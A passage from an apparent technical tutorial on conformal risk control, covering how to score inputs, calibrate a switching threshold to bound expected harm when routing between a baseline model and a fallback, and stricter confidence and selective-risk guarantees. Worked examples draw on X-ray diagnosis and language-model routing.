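The ideal score also depends on what the system observes. If a further measurement divided group C into halves with baseline harm of 55% and 5%, the operator could avert the necessary 2.7 points of harm by switching only 4.9% of inputs. Even with perfect foresight, the operator would have to switch 2.7% of inputs, because each switch averts at most one harm.

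So far every switch has counted the same, but switching loses more reward on some inputs than on others. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, consider a system that either uses a model's output, earning a reward that can vary, or withholds it. They limit the expected harm from the outputs used, which is the same constraint that applies with an exact-safe fallback. They prove that, for a large calibration set, the best score ranks inputs by expected harm divided by expected reward.

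In the X-ray case, the reward for keeping the baseline could be the cost of the test the patient avoids. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of harm and needs a test costing 10 units, while another has a 5% risk and needs a test costing 1 unit. Testing averts 0.03 expected harms per unit for the first patient and 0.05 for the second, so the lower-risk patient should be switched first. Bai and Jin found that dividing by the reward seldom changed the ranking much in real datasets, but it affected decisions in some simulations. An operator whose fallback costs about the same for every input can skip the division.

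### Estimating the score from training data

If there is a finite list of outcomes, the operator can fit a model to the training data that gives each outcome y an estimated probability f̂_y(x). The estimated harm of an action is the total probability of the outcomes for which it would do harm:

ĝ(a, x) = Σ_y 1{ℓ(a, y) ≥ c} · f̂_y(x).

The plug-in score is the baseline's estimated harm minus the smallest estimated harm of any action:

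s(x) = ĝ(π₀(x), x) − min_a ĝ(a, x).

This is the same calculation as in the first table of this section, but it uses fitted probabilities instead of true ones. For the X-ray system, Joshi and colleagues took Inception-V3, an image-recognition network trained on general photographs, and trained it further on the X-rays to produce the probabilities. An operator who changes the cutoff or the loss table can recompute the sums without refitting the model.

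Predicting harm directly is sometimes simpler. To route questions between two language models, Joshi and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions, one predicting whether the small model would answer wrongly and the other whether the large one would. The predictors were the two models' internal activations, taken halfway through each network at the last token of the question. The score was the difference between the two predictions, or zero if negative.

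Computing this score means running every question partway through the large model, even if the small model ends up answering. The paper's formula for total computation counts only the model that answers. Reading a question takes much less computation than reasoning at length about it, but an operator comparing total computation should include the large model's reading of every question.

Computing a score can make a switching system use more compute than always running the fallback. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) scored each question by its semantic entropy, which measures how much ten answers from a small model disagreed in meaning. From parameter counts, they estimated that one large-model answer took as much compute as 12 small-model answers. Accuracy was highest when the system switched on 56% of questions, but it then used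 the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per question, compared with 12 for sending every question to the large model. With five answers per question instead of ten, the total fell to between 9.8 and 11.6, and accuracy was still better than the large model's alone.

They also found that an elaborate score may do little better than a trivial one. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A score based only on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 0.84 and 0.83. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, semantic entropy did much better than a count of the steps in the reference solution (0.87 against 0.65). It is worth trying a simple score before building a complicated one.

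When the fallback is exactly safe, only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 2%, 10% and 60% for the three groups above still lead to the right switches even though they are wrong as probabilities, so correcting them does little to reduce switching.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make a similar point about classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. They compare such a classifier with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones, and attribute part of the shortfall to ranking error. Common recalibration methods barely reduce this error because they stretch or compress the scores but rarely reorder them. Scores that use richer features of the input, or combine several models, can reduce it.

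### Scoring harm or scoring benefit

Ranking inputs by the baseline's risk alone can waste many switches when the fallback also fails on the hardest inputs. For example, the baseline might be a small model and the fallback a larger one, with three kinds of question to answer.

| Questions | Share | Baseline wrong | Fallback wrong | Benefit of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
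| Medium | 30% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The baseline is wrong 35% of the time, and the operator wants to reduce this to 25%. If the score ranks questions by the benefit of switching, the medium questions come first, and switching 25% of all questions is enough, since 25% × 40% = 10%. If it ranks them by the baseline's harm, the hard questions come first. Switching all the hard questions, which make up 20% of the total, averts only 1 point of harm. To avert the other 9 points, the operator has to switch medium questions amounting to another 22.5% of the total, which brings the share switched to 42.5%.

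On the mathematics problems used by Pishehvar and colleagues, the small model was wrong 62.8% of the time, and both the small and large models were wrong 42.8% of the time. Even if a score had identified every mistake by the small model, about two-thirds of the switches would have been wasted because the large model was also wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting that the small model was wrong, but only 0.73 for predicting that the small model was wrong and the large model was right. In a small preliminary sample of questions about obscure facts, both models were wrong 72% of the time. Neither model had learned the facts, so looking up the answer would have been a better fallback than switching to a larger model.

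In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study the reverse of the budget problem, limiting the number of switches and minimising errors. The best rule again ranks inputs by the difference between the two models' chances of being right. Ranking by the baseline's confidence alone works equally well if it gives the same order, as it does when the fallback is equally likely to fail on every input.

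They describe two situations in which the orders can differ sharply. A specialist fallback may be almost perfect on some classes and no better than guessing on the rest, so a score based on the baseline's risk sends it inputs that the baseline would handle better. When data are randomly mislabelled, both models appear to do no better than chance on the affected inputs, so a harm score switches those inputs even though switching gains nothing.

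Comparing the two error rates is an older idea than language-model routing. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) divided eye photographs between doctors and an algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Their triage score was the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%, while dividing the images reduced it to about 3.5%. Part of this gain came from giving the remaining images to more doctors rather than from the score. Still, predicting human and algorithmic error separately worked better than using the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

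A harm score can still perform well with an imperfect fallback. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a probe, a small model that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate, before the language model answers, the chance that its answer will be correct. If that chance is below a threshold, the system sends the question to a stronger model. In one test on mathematics problems, this matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. The stronger model failed on 8.8% of the problems, so both models failed on at most 8.8%.

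Benefit is also harder to estimate than harm. If the estimates of the baseline's and the fallback's harm each have a typical error of 5 percentage points, and the errors are independent, their difference has a typical error of about 7 points, which can easily hide a benefit of 3 points. The accuracy of the probabilities also matters here, because rescaling one of the estimates can change the order of the differences. Suppose the estimated harms are 60% for the baseline and 45% for the fallback on one input, and 30% and 10% on another. The benefits are 15 and 20 points, so the second input switches first. If the fallback's true harm is half its estimate on both inputs, the benefits are actually 37.5 and 25 points, and the first input should have switched before the second.

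Alternatively, the operator can train a single model to predict the difference in harm directly. The operator labels each training case +1 if only the baseline does harm, −1 if only the fallback does, and 0 otherwise. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a version of this for classifiers and found that it worked considerably better than using the baseline's confidence as the score in settings with specialist fallbacks and with mislabelled data.

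Fitting any benefit score requires knowing what would have happened under each action, and past data don't show this when the action changes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives an example from unemployment insurance in which the predicted duration of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the intervention helped. In such cases the operator needs a randomised experiment to learn who benefits, since even a very good prediction of need could rank people in the wrong order for benefit.

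If the fallback is exactly safe, a harm score is both the right choice and the simpler one. If the fallback sometimes fails, the operator can set aside part of the training data, fit both kinds of score on the rest, and choose the one that meets the budget with fewer switches on the data set aside.

### What a poor score costs

When the fallback is exactly safe, a poor score causes extra switching, but the harm bound still holds. If the score ranks dangerous inputs too low, the calibration cases contain more harm at any given threshold, so the operator has to lower the threshold and switch more often. Bai and Jin prove that their guarantee holds for any score when the cases are exchangeable. The next section contains a proof of the corresponding result for switching.

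In the three-group example, suppose the operator can break ties and sets the threshold so that harm is exactly 2%. The quality of the score then affects only the switch rate.

| Order in which groups switch | Inputs switched | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A (ideal) | 9% | 2% |
| B, C, A | 26% | 2% |
| Random | 57% | 2% |
| A, B, C (reversed) | 93% | 2% |

A poor score can also change who bears the harm. Under the ideal order, group C suffers 0.3 of the 2 points of harm. If group B switches first, group C suffers 1.3 points, because more of its members stay with a baseline that harms 30% of them.

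The bound also holds with a poor score if the fallback never causes more harm than the original policy and the fallback's own harm is below the harm budget. If the fallback can cause new harm, a poor score may select exactly the inputs where it does, and the guarantee then needs further assumptions.

### Why the score must be fixed before calibration

The guarantee holds even with a poor score, provided that the operator built the score without using the calibration outcomes. Suppose the baseline does harm in 47 of 1,000 calibration cases. A flexible model trained on these cases could memorise them, giving those 47 a score of 1 and every other input a score of 0. With the threshold at 1, the system would switch all 47 and appear to cause no harm. But every new input would score 0 and stay with the baseline, so the true harm rate would still be about 4.7%, more than twice the 2% budget.

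Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the fitted score and fallback as fixed independently of the calibration and test data. This rules out comparing finished scores on the calibration data, and also using calibration outcomes to select features or decide when to stop training.

Bai and Jin use a slightly weaker requirement, that the calibration and new cases remain exchangeable once each has its score. In a network of linked records, for example, a model may learn from the features of every record, including the new ones, as long as the training outcomes come from a separate set of records. Using the features of the calibration cases but not those of the new case could break exchangeability, so the simplest safe practice is to finish the score on training data alone. If the operator later retrains the score, they have to set a new threshold with cases that were not used in the retraining.

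## Calibrating the threshold to bound expected harm

Once the score and the fallback are fixed, the operator must choose the threshold τ. Joshi and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which harm among the calibration cases, plus one imaginary harmful case, stays within the budget. If the fallback is exact-safe, this choice keeps expected harm at or below ε for any number of calibration cases.

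### The algorithm

The operator starts with n calibration cases, each an input with a known outcome, and follows five steps.

1. Compute the score of every case, and note whether the baseline's action would have caused harm.
2. List the candidate thresholds: 0, each distinct score, and the formal value above 1 that means "never switch".
3. For each candidate t, count the harmful cases with scores below t, which would stay with the baseline. Call this count H(t).
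4. Add one and divide by n + 1, which gives R⁺(t) = (H(t) + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Set τ to the largest candidate for which R⁺(t) ≤ ε. If no candidate qualifies, set τ = 0.

The list of candidates can be this short because H(t) changes only when t passes a calibration score. Here is the calculation for nine cases and a budget of 20%.

| Score t | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
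|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline does harm | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| H(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R⁺(t) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Never switching would leave all four harmful cases with the baseline, giving an R⁺ of 50%. The largest candidate threshold within the budget is 0.30, so the four cases with scores of 0.30 or more switch to the fallback. One harmful case, with a score of 0.08, stays with the baseline.

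There is a shortcut. The budget allows k harmful cases to stay with the baseline, where

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ − 1

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The threshold is the score of the next harmful case, counting up from the lowest score. If there are no more than k harmful cases in total, the algorithm never switches.

With n = 999 and ε = 2%, k is 19, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 2% and one more case would make it 2.1%. Suppose the baseline does harm in 40 of the 999 cases, about the rate of the X-ray baseline. The operator sorts the scores of those 40 cases and uses the 20th lowest as τ. The 19 harmful cases that score below τ stay with the baseline. The other 21 switch to the fallback, as does every harmless case that scores τ or higher.

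### Why expected harm stays within the budget

With an exact-safe fallback, a case z = (x, y) suffers harm only if the baseline would harm it and its score is below the threshold:

L(z; τ) = 1{ℓ(π₀(x), y) ≥ c} · 1{s(x) < τ}.

As τ rises, this loss stays at 0 for a harmless case, while for a harmful case it jumps from 0 to 1 when τ passes the score and stays there. The loss is therefore monotone in τ for every case. The proof needs this property, which is stronger than requiring only that the average loss rise with τ.

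By Theorem 4.4 of Joshi and colleagues, the expected harm on the new case is at most ε if the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and the fallback is exact-safe. As before, the score must be fixed independently of all these cases.

To prove it, write N = n + 1 and imagine that someone knows the outcomes of all N cases. This person can compute two kinds of threshold:

- τ_all is the highest candidate threshold at which at most Nε of the N cases suffer harm. At least one candidate always qualifies, since a threshold of 0 causes no harm.
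- τ₋ᵢ is the threshold that the algorithm produces from the other n cases when case i is left out. The threshold in actual use is the one that leaves out the new case.

No leave-one-out threshold is higher than τ_all. At τ₋ᵢ, the algorithm ensures that the number of harmed cases among the other n, plus one, is at most Nε. Case i can add at most one to the number harmed, so at most Nε of all N cases suffer harm at τ₋ᵢ. That makes τ₋ᵢ one of the thresholds that qualify, and τ_all is the highest of those. (If the algorithm found no qualifying candidate, τ₋ᵢ is 0 and the conclusion is immediate.)

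Monotonicity now gives L(zᵢ; τ₋ᵢ) ≤ L(zᵢ; τ_all) for each case. Averaging over the N cases,

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; τ₋ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; τ_all) ≤ ε.

If the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of the N, and the operator calibrates on the rest. The new case's expected harm therefore equals the expected value of the average on the left, which is at most ε.

Adding a tenth, harmless case to the nine above illustrates the proof. The harmful cases still have scores of 0.08, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85. Suppose one of the ten is the new case and the operator calibrates on the other nine, setting the threshold at their second-lowest harmful score. If the new case is the one at 0.08 or 0.30, the threshold is 0.60, so the case stays with the baseline and suffers harm. If it is the one at 0.60 or 0.85, the threshold is 0.30 and the case switches. Two of the ten possible new cases therefore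 suffer harm, which exactly meets the 20% budget.

In general, when no scores tie and the N cases include at least k + 1 harmful ones, exactly k + 1 of them result in harm in this way. Expected harm is then (k + 1)/(n + 1), so the added 1 is the smallest correction that works. An operator who left it out and kept the harm rate on 100 calibration cases at or below 2% would allow 2 harmful cases, and expected harm would be 3/101, or 3.0%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the same mistake would give 2.1%.

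*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first uses monotonicity to show that the procedure is stable, meaning that leaving each case out of its own calibration doesn't raise average harm above the level reached by calibrating on all N cases. The second derives the bound from stability and exchangeability. Because the second part doesn't use monotonicity, it also applies to fallbacks that can cause new harm, as long as stability can be shown another way.

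### When there are too few calibration cases

At a threshold of 0, every input switches to the fallback and H(0) is zero, but R⁺(0) is still 1/(n + 1). If ε is smaller than that, no candidate threshold qualifies, so the algorithm sets τ = 0 and returns a warning flag. The bound still holds because an exact-safe fallback causes no harm, but the baseline is never used.

To avoid this, the operator needs n ≥ 1/ε − 1 calibration cases.

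| Harm budget ε | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

A better algorithm wouldn't remove this requirement. Suppose the baseline causes harm in exactly one of n + 1 cases, all with the same score, and one case is chosen at random as the new case while the other n form the calibration set. With probability 1/(n + 1), the new case is the harmful one and the calibration set contains no harm. Any rule that keeps the baseline when the calibration set contains no harm therefore causes harm with probability at least 1/(n + 1), which exceeds any smaller harm budget.

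With a budget of 0.1%, the minimum of 999 cases is enough to avoid total fallback, but k is 0, so no harmful case can stay with the baseline and τ equals the lowest score of any harmful case. One harmful case with a very low score, or one harmless case that a reviewer mislabelled as harmful, could then send nearly every input to the fallback. With 4,999 cases, four harmful cases could stay with the baseline, and one unusual case would matter much less.

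The warning flag should have a separate alarm. A monitor that tracks only harm would report excellent results for a system that always uses an exact-safe fallback, because such a system never produces that harm.

### Losses that measure severity

The same method works when the loss is a number rather than a yes or no. In their paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the loss never exceeds some number B and can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. In the notation used here, τ is the largest threshold for which

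(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The imaginary extra case now has the worst possible loss, B, and ε has the same units as the loss. The proof also requires the loss under the most cautious setting to be at most ε on every case. An exact-safe fallback meets this requirement because its loss is zero.

This lets the operator recover some of the severity that the cutoff discards. In the X-ray system, let the loss be ℓ when ℓ is at least 7, and zero otherwise, so that B = 10. Suppose the operator accepts an average loss of 0.2 points per patient and has 999 calibration cases. The losses of the cases left with the baseline can then total at most 190 points. That allows 19 patients with untreated pneumonia, at 10 points each, or 23 healthy patients on antibiotics, at 8 points each.

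The operator can't use this method to limit the plain average loss from the table, because that loss is not monotone. Moving a healthy patient from "no action" to testing raises that patient's loss from 0 to 6.

When harm is a yes or no, the algorithm is the same as conformal prediction with a separate calibration set. If each harmful case is assigned its score and each harmless case infinity, τ is the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of these n values. Conformal prediction sets its cutoff the same way, but counts down from the largest value. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a limit on how cautious conformal risk control can be. For independent cases with losses that don't jump at any particular threshold, expected loss is at least ε − 2B/(n + 1). For a yes-or-no loss, it is at most 1/(n + 1) below ε, or 0.1 percentage points with 999 cases. Switching comes this close to the budget only if the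 baseline alone would exceed it, since otherwise there is too little harm to reach it.

A no-worse fallback also has a monotone loss, but it can do harm on an individual case. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement on the most cautious setting, so the proof above fails for collections of N cases in which the fallback alone does harm at a rate above ε. Repairing the proof adds a term to the bound, equal to the expected amount by which the fallback's harm rate in the collection exceeds ε. This term is usually tiny. For a fallback that harms 1% of independent cases, a 2% budget and 999 calibration cases, it is less than 0.001 percentage points.

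### How much true harm varies between calibration sets

The theorem bounds the average harm over calibration sets, but the operator has only one. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives how the true coverage of prediction sets varies from one calibration set to another. One can also calculate exactly how much the true harm varies under the switching rule.

Suppose the cases are drawn independently from one distribution and the scores are continuous, so no two are equal. Let h(t) be the probability that a new case has a score below t and would result in harm under the baseline. This is the true harm rate at threshold t, and it equals the baseline's overall harm rate p₀ when the system never switches.

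Give each harmful calibration case the number h(s), where s is its score, and give each harmless one a random number between p₀ and 1. Taken together, these n numbers behave like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Since τ is the score of the (k + 1)-th lowest harmful case, h(τ) is the (k + 1)-th smallest of n uniform draws. The (k + 1)-th smallest of n uniform draws has a well-known distribution:

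h(τ) ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k).

This requires at least k + 1 harmful cases in the calibration set. With fewer, the algorithm never switches and the true harm rate is p₀. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same argument for prediction sets in their textbook and note that the cases must be independent. Exchangeability is enough for the bound on the average, but it doesn't ensure that the calibration scores resemble the distribution that later cases come from.

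The Beta distribution has mean μ = (k + 1)/(n + 1) and variance μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2). For k = 19 and n = 999, the mean is 2% and the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points. About 47% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true harm rate exceeds the 2% budget, and 90% give a rate between 1.3% and 2.8%. The table shows how this depends on the number of cases when the budget is the same and the baseline harms more than 3% of inputs.

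| Calibration cases | Harmful cases allowed to stay | Standard deviation | Chance that true harm exceeds 2% | Chance that it exceeds 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 1.96 points | 37% | 22% |
| 199 | 3 | 0.99 points | 44% | 15% |
| 999 | 19 | 0.44 points | 47% | 2% |
| 4,999 | 99 | 0.20 points | 49% | below 0.01% |

More data makes large overshoots rare, but the chance of exceeding 2% at all rises towards one half, because the distribution becomes more symmetric around its mean, which equals the budget. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that, for prediction sets, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while its tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. An operator who wants true harm below 2% with a stated confidence has to set a target below 2% and accept more switching.

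The spread is larger relative to the budget when the budget is small. The standard deviation is roughly the budget divided by √(k + 1), where k is the number of harmful cases the budget allows. With a budget of 0.1% and the minimum of 999 cases, the standard deviation is about as large as the budget. The true harm rate then exceeds 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets and 0.2% for 14%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for a 90% coverage target. At the corresponding 10% error rate, 1,000 cases allow about 100 errors. For the same relative precision, an operator needs about 5,000 cases with a harm budget of 2% and about 100,000 with a budget of 0.1%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows how to find the smallest calibration set that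 keeps the long-run rate within a chosen distance of its target with a chosen probability. Keeping true harm within half a percentage point of 2% with 95% probability takes about 3,000 cases.

Treating more patients doesn't average this error away, because they all share the same threshold. Over 10,000 patients, a system with 999 calibration cases and a 2% budget causes 200 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 46. If the true harm rate were exactly 2%, the standard deviation would be only 14.

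The baseline can also exceed the budget without the calibration set showing it. If the baseline harms 2.5% of inputs, about 13% of calibration sets of 999 cases contain 19 or fewer harmful ones. With those sets, the algorithm never switches, and harm stays at 2.5%.

A test set helps detect an unlucky threshold, but *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that a finite test set adds its own noise. With 999 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the measured harm rate has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the true rate. A measured rate of 2.6% would therefore not be unusual, even if the operator had done everything correctly.

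Joshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with four classes, 200 calibration cases and a harm budget of 18%. The baseline did harm 23.2% of the time. The formula allows 35 harmful calibration cases to stay with the baseline, which gives an expected harm of 36/201, or 17.9%. Harm averaged 17.5% over 40 repetitions, a difference well within chance. The system kept the baseline's action on 89.6% of inputs, compared with 91.4% for a policy that used the true probabilities.

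In the polyp experiment described earlier, where the limit was 10%, the measured rate had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across data splits. Angelopoulos and colleagues also calibrated a system that lists the objects in a photograph, using 4,000 images and the same 10% limit on the share of objects missed. It missed 9.96% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Both standard deviations include noise from the test images.

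### Implementation errors

Each of the following mistakes can invalidate the bound or cause needless switching, usually without producing an error message.

Training data can get into the calibration set even when the operator splits the files carefully. If a patient has several X-rays and the operator splits by image, the model may have trained on one image and the operator may calibrate on an almost identical one. Splitting by patient prevents this.

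Choosing a score after seeing its calibration results can push expected harm over the budget. Suppose the baseline does harm in 40 of 999 calibration cases, and the operator tries 20 scores that are just random numbers. Any one of them, chosen in advance, would give an expected harm of about 2%. The operator instead keeps the score that sends the fewest inputs to the fallback, which is the one that happened to be high on the harmful calibration cases. That match was chance and doesn't carry over to new cases, so expected harm rises to about 2.5%.

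*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this with three samples, all separate from the training data. The operator uses a pilot sample to find a provisional setting for each candidate score and a selection sample to choose among the scores. The operator then discards the provisional setting and calibrates the chosen score on the unused third sample. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) covers methods that choose different scores for different inputs. It converts the scores to ranks to make them comparable, then recalibrates, but the selection rule must still be independent of the calibration data.

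Tied scores cause problems when the calibration code and the deployed code treat them differently. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same score, using the three groups from the previous section, with baseline harm of 1%, 5% and 30%. Among 999 calibration cases, about 17 harmful ones fall in groups A and B and 30 in group C. The 20th-lowest harmful score, which sets τ, is therefore group C's score. Switching at or above τ sends group C to the fallback and leaves harm at 1.7%. Switching only above τ sends nobody to the fallback, and harm stays at 4.7%. Rounding the scores in one program but not the other can have a similar effect.

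When both programs follow the same rule, the bound still holds despite ties, but the system switches more often than it needs to. In about a quarter of calibration sets, groups A and B contain 20 or more harmful cases, so τ drops to group B's score. The system then switches on 30% of inputs instead of 10%, and harm falls to 0.7%. Averaged over calibration sets, expected harm is about 1.4%, well below the permitted 2%. Breaking ties at random closes this gap, as long as the operator does so for both calibration cases and new inputs.

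Noisy harm labels change what the theorem bounds, because the algorithm counts recorded harm. If reviewers miss one harmful case in five at random, a bound of 2% on recorded harm allows 2.5% true harm. True harm can be higher still if reviewers look less carefully at images with low scores, which stay with the baseline. False alarms have the opposite effect and make the system switch to the fallback more often. If reviewers wrongly record harm in 1% of harmless cases, these errors use up about half of the 19 recorded harms allowed in the example.

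Some outcomes may be unknown, for example because a patient never returned. Dropping those cases leaves a calibration set that no longer represents new patients. Counting them as harmful keeps the bound valid but causes more switching to the fallback.

Recalibrating until the result looks good biases the threshold upward, which can push expected harm over the budget. Suppose an operator with a harm budget of 2% calibrates the same score on five separate sets of 999 cases and keeps the highest threshold. Expected harm is then about 2.5%, and the true harm rate exceeds the budget 96% of the time. Calibrating once on all 4,995 cases would have kept expected harm below 2%, and the true rate would have varied less than half as much as it does between sets of 999.

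Repeated calibration is legitimate if the operator plans it in advance and uses new cases each time. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) analyses multi-stage procedures in which the operator calibrates each stage on its own set of cases and may refit the score between stages. For continuous scores, the distribution of the true coverage depends only on the number of cases and the target at each stage, so refitting the score does not change it.

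## Choosing a stricter guarantee than a bound on average harm

A system can meet its bound on expected harm and still fall short of what its operator wanted. The calibration set may, by chance, have produced a threshold that allows too much harm. Harm among the inputs left with the baseline may be several times the overall rate, and most of it may fall on one group of people. Stricter guarantees can address each of these problems, but they require more calibration data and usually cause more switching.

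### Confidence in the threshold in use

As shown above, a threshold set with 999 calibration cases and a 2% budget has a true harm rate above 2% about 47% of the time. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, show how to make this unlikely. The operator chooses a failure probability δ, such as 5%, and calibrates so that

P(h(τ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

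Here h(τ) is the true harm rate at the chosen threshold, and the probability is over the draw of the calibration set.

When harm is a yes or no, the calculation needs only the binomial distribution. If the true harm rate at some threshold were exactly ε, the number of harmful cases left with the baseline would follow a binomial distribution with n trials and probability ε. The operator accepts the threshold only if a count as low as the observed one would then be unlikely. In practice, this means finding the largest k for which

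P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k) ≤ δ

and leaving k harmful cases with the baseline. As before, τ is the score of the next harmful case, counting up from the lowest score.

For 999 cases and a 2% budget, the probability of 12 or fewer harmful cases is 3.8%, and the probability of 13 or fewer is 6.5%. A guarantee at 95% confidence therefore allows 12 harmful cases to stay, compared with 19 under the bound on average harm.

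| Guarantee | Harmful cases allowed to stay | Average true harm | Chance that true harm exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm only | 19 | 2.0% | 47% |
| 90% confidence | 13 | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| 95% confidence | 12 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 99% confidence | 9 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The last column agrees with the Beta distribution of true harm in the previous section.

The operator compares many thresholds on the same data, which would normally require a correction for multiple comparisons. No correction is needed here because the count of harmful cases never falls as the threshold rises. Let τ\* be the threshold at which true harm equals ε. If the deployed threshold has true harm above ε, it must lie above τ\*, so τ\* must also have passed the test. The probability that τ\* passes is at most δ, however many other thresholds the operator tried.

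The stricter guarantee requires more switching. In the three-group example, the baseline causes harm on 1%, 5% and 30% of inputs in groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of all inputs. If the operator breaks ties at random, reducing true harm from 2% to 1.3% means switching 18% of inputs instead of 9%. More calibration data reduces the extra switching. With 4,999 calibration cases, 83 harmful ones may stay on the baseline, average harm is about 1.7%, and the operator switches about 10% of inputs.

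The stricter guarantee also requires a larger minimum calibration set than the average bound. Even if no harmful case stays with the baseline, the test requires (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. At 95% confidence, a 2% budget requires at least 149 cases, compared with 49 for the average bound, and a 0.1% budget requires at least 2,995.

The choice of statistical bound matters most when the budget is small. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook alternative, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured harm rate. For 999 cases at 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 2% budget even with no harm in the calibration set. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses, and a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary for losses that measure severity. They also prove that no useful bound of this type exists if the loss can be arbitrarily large and nothing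 else limits its distribution.

These confidence statements require independent cases, so a set of 999 X-rays from 333 patients would not qualify. If an operator calibrates separately at 20 hospitals, each with 95% confidence, up to one hospital on average may exceed the budget.

### Harm among the inputs left with the baseline

Selective risk is the rate of harm among the inputs that stay with the baseline. If the fallback is exact-safe, it equals overall harm divided by the share of inputs kept:

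selective risk = h(τ) / P(s(X) < τ).

A system that harms 1% of all inputs has a selective risk of 5% if the baseline handles only a fifth of them. The difference is small in the X-ray case, where the baseline handles 94% of images and an overall harm rate of 2% corresponds to a selective risk of 2.1%. The distinction matters when the fallback handles most inputs and people rely on the baseline's remaining decisions because the system let them through.

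Bai and Jin suggest limiting overall harm when the operator can tolerate a fixed total, and limiting selective risk when only low-risk cases should reach the model. If the fallback causes no harm, a limit on selective risk also limits overall harm, because overall harm is never greater than selective risk.

Selective risk can fall as the threshold rises, even with an exact-safe fallback. Raising the threshold adds inputs to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so selective risk rises only if the added inputs are harmed at a higher rate than those already kept. If the score is badly wrong about a small set of inputs that it rates as the safest, a low threshold keeps mostly those inputs, and raising it can lower selective risk by adding inputs that are harmed less often.

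| Inputs, from lowest score | Share | Baseline harm | Overall harm if kept up to here | Selective risk if kept up to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 10% | 6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Middle scores | 60% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Highest scores | 30% | 8% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

If an operator responded to a selective risk of 1.7% by lowering the threshold to the one in the first row, the selective risk would rise to 6%. A perfect score would prevent this in the population, but the rate measured on calibration cases would still rise and fall as the threshold changes. For the nine cases in the previous section, that rate goes from 0% to 33% when the third kept case is added, falls to 20% after the fifth, and returns to 33% with the sixth. The proof for average harm therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the argument that the operator needs no correction for trying many thresholds.

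A bound that holds on average over all inputs can also fail badly on the inputs a system selects. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, tested this on 35 tabular datasets. For each input, the system used either a simple decision tree or the fallback, a forest of 1,500 trees. Harm meant that the tree's error exceeded the forest's by more than a set tolerance. One method predicted an upper limit on this excess error, valid for 80% of all inputs, and used the tree wherever the limit was within the tolerance. In 56% of the combinations of dataset and tolerance where it used the tree at all, the harm rate on the inputs selected for the tree exceeded 20%. With a more flexible prediction model, that share rose to 72%. This happens because the method tends to select inputs for which the predicted limit is too low.

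### Methods for bounding selective risk

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method that doesn't need monotonicity. They treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis, "the risk here is above the limit", and approve the threshold if the calibration data reject the hypothesis. For selective risk, the test uses only the calibration cases that the threshold would keep. If there are n(τ) of them, k of which are harmful, and the limit is β, the test is

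P(Bin(n(τ), β) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

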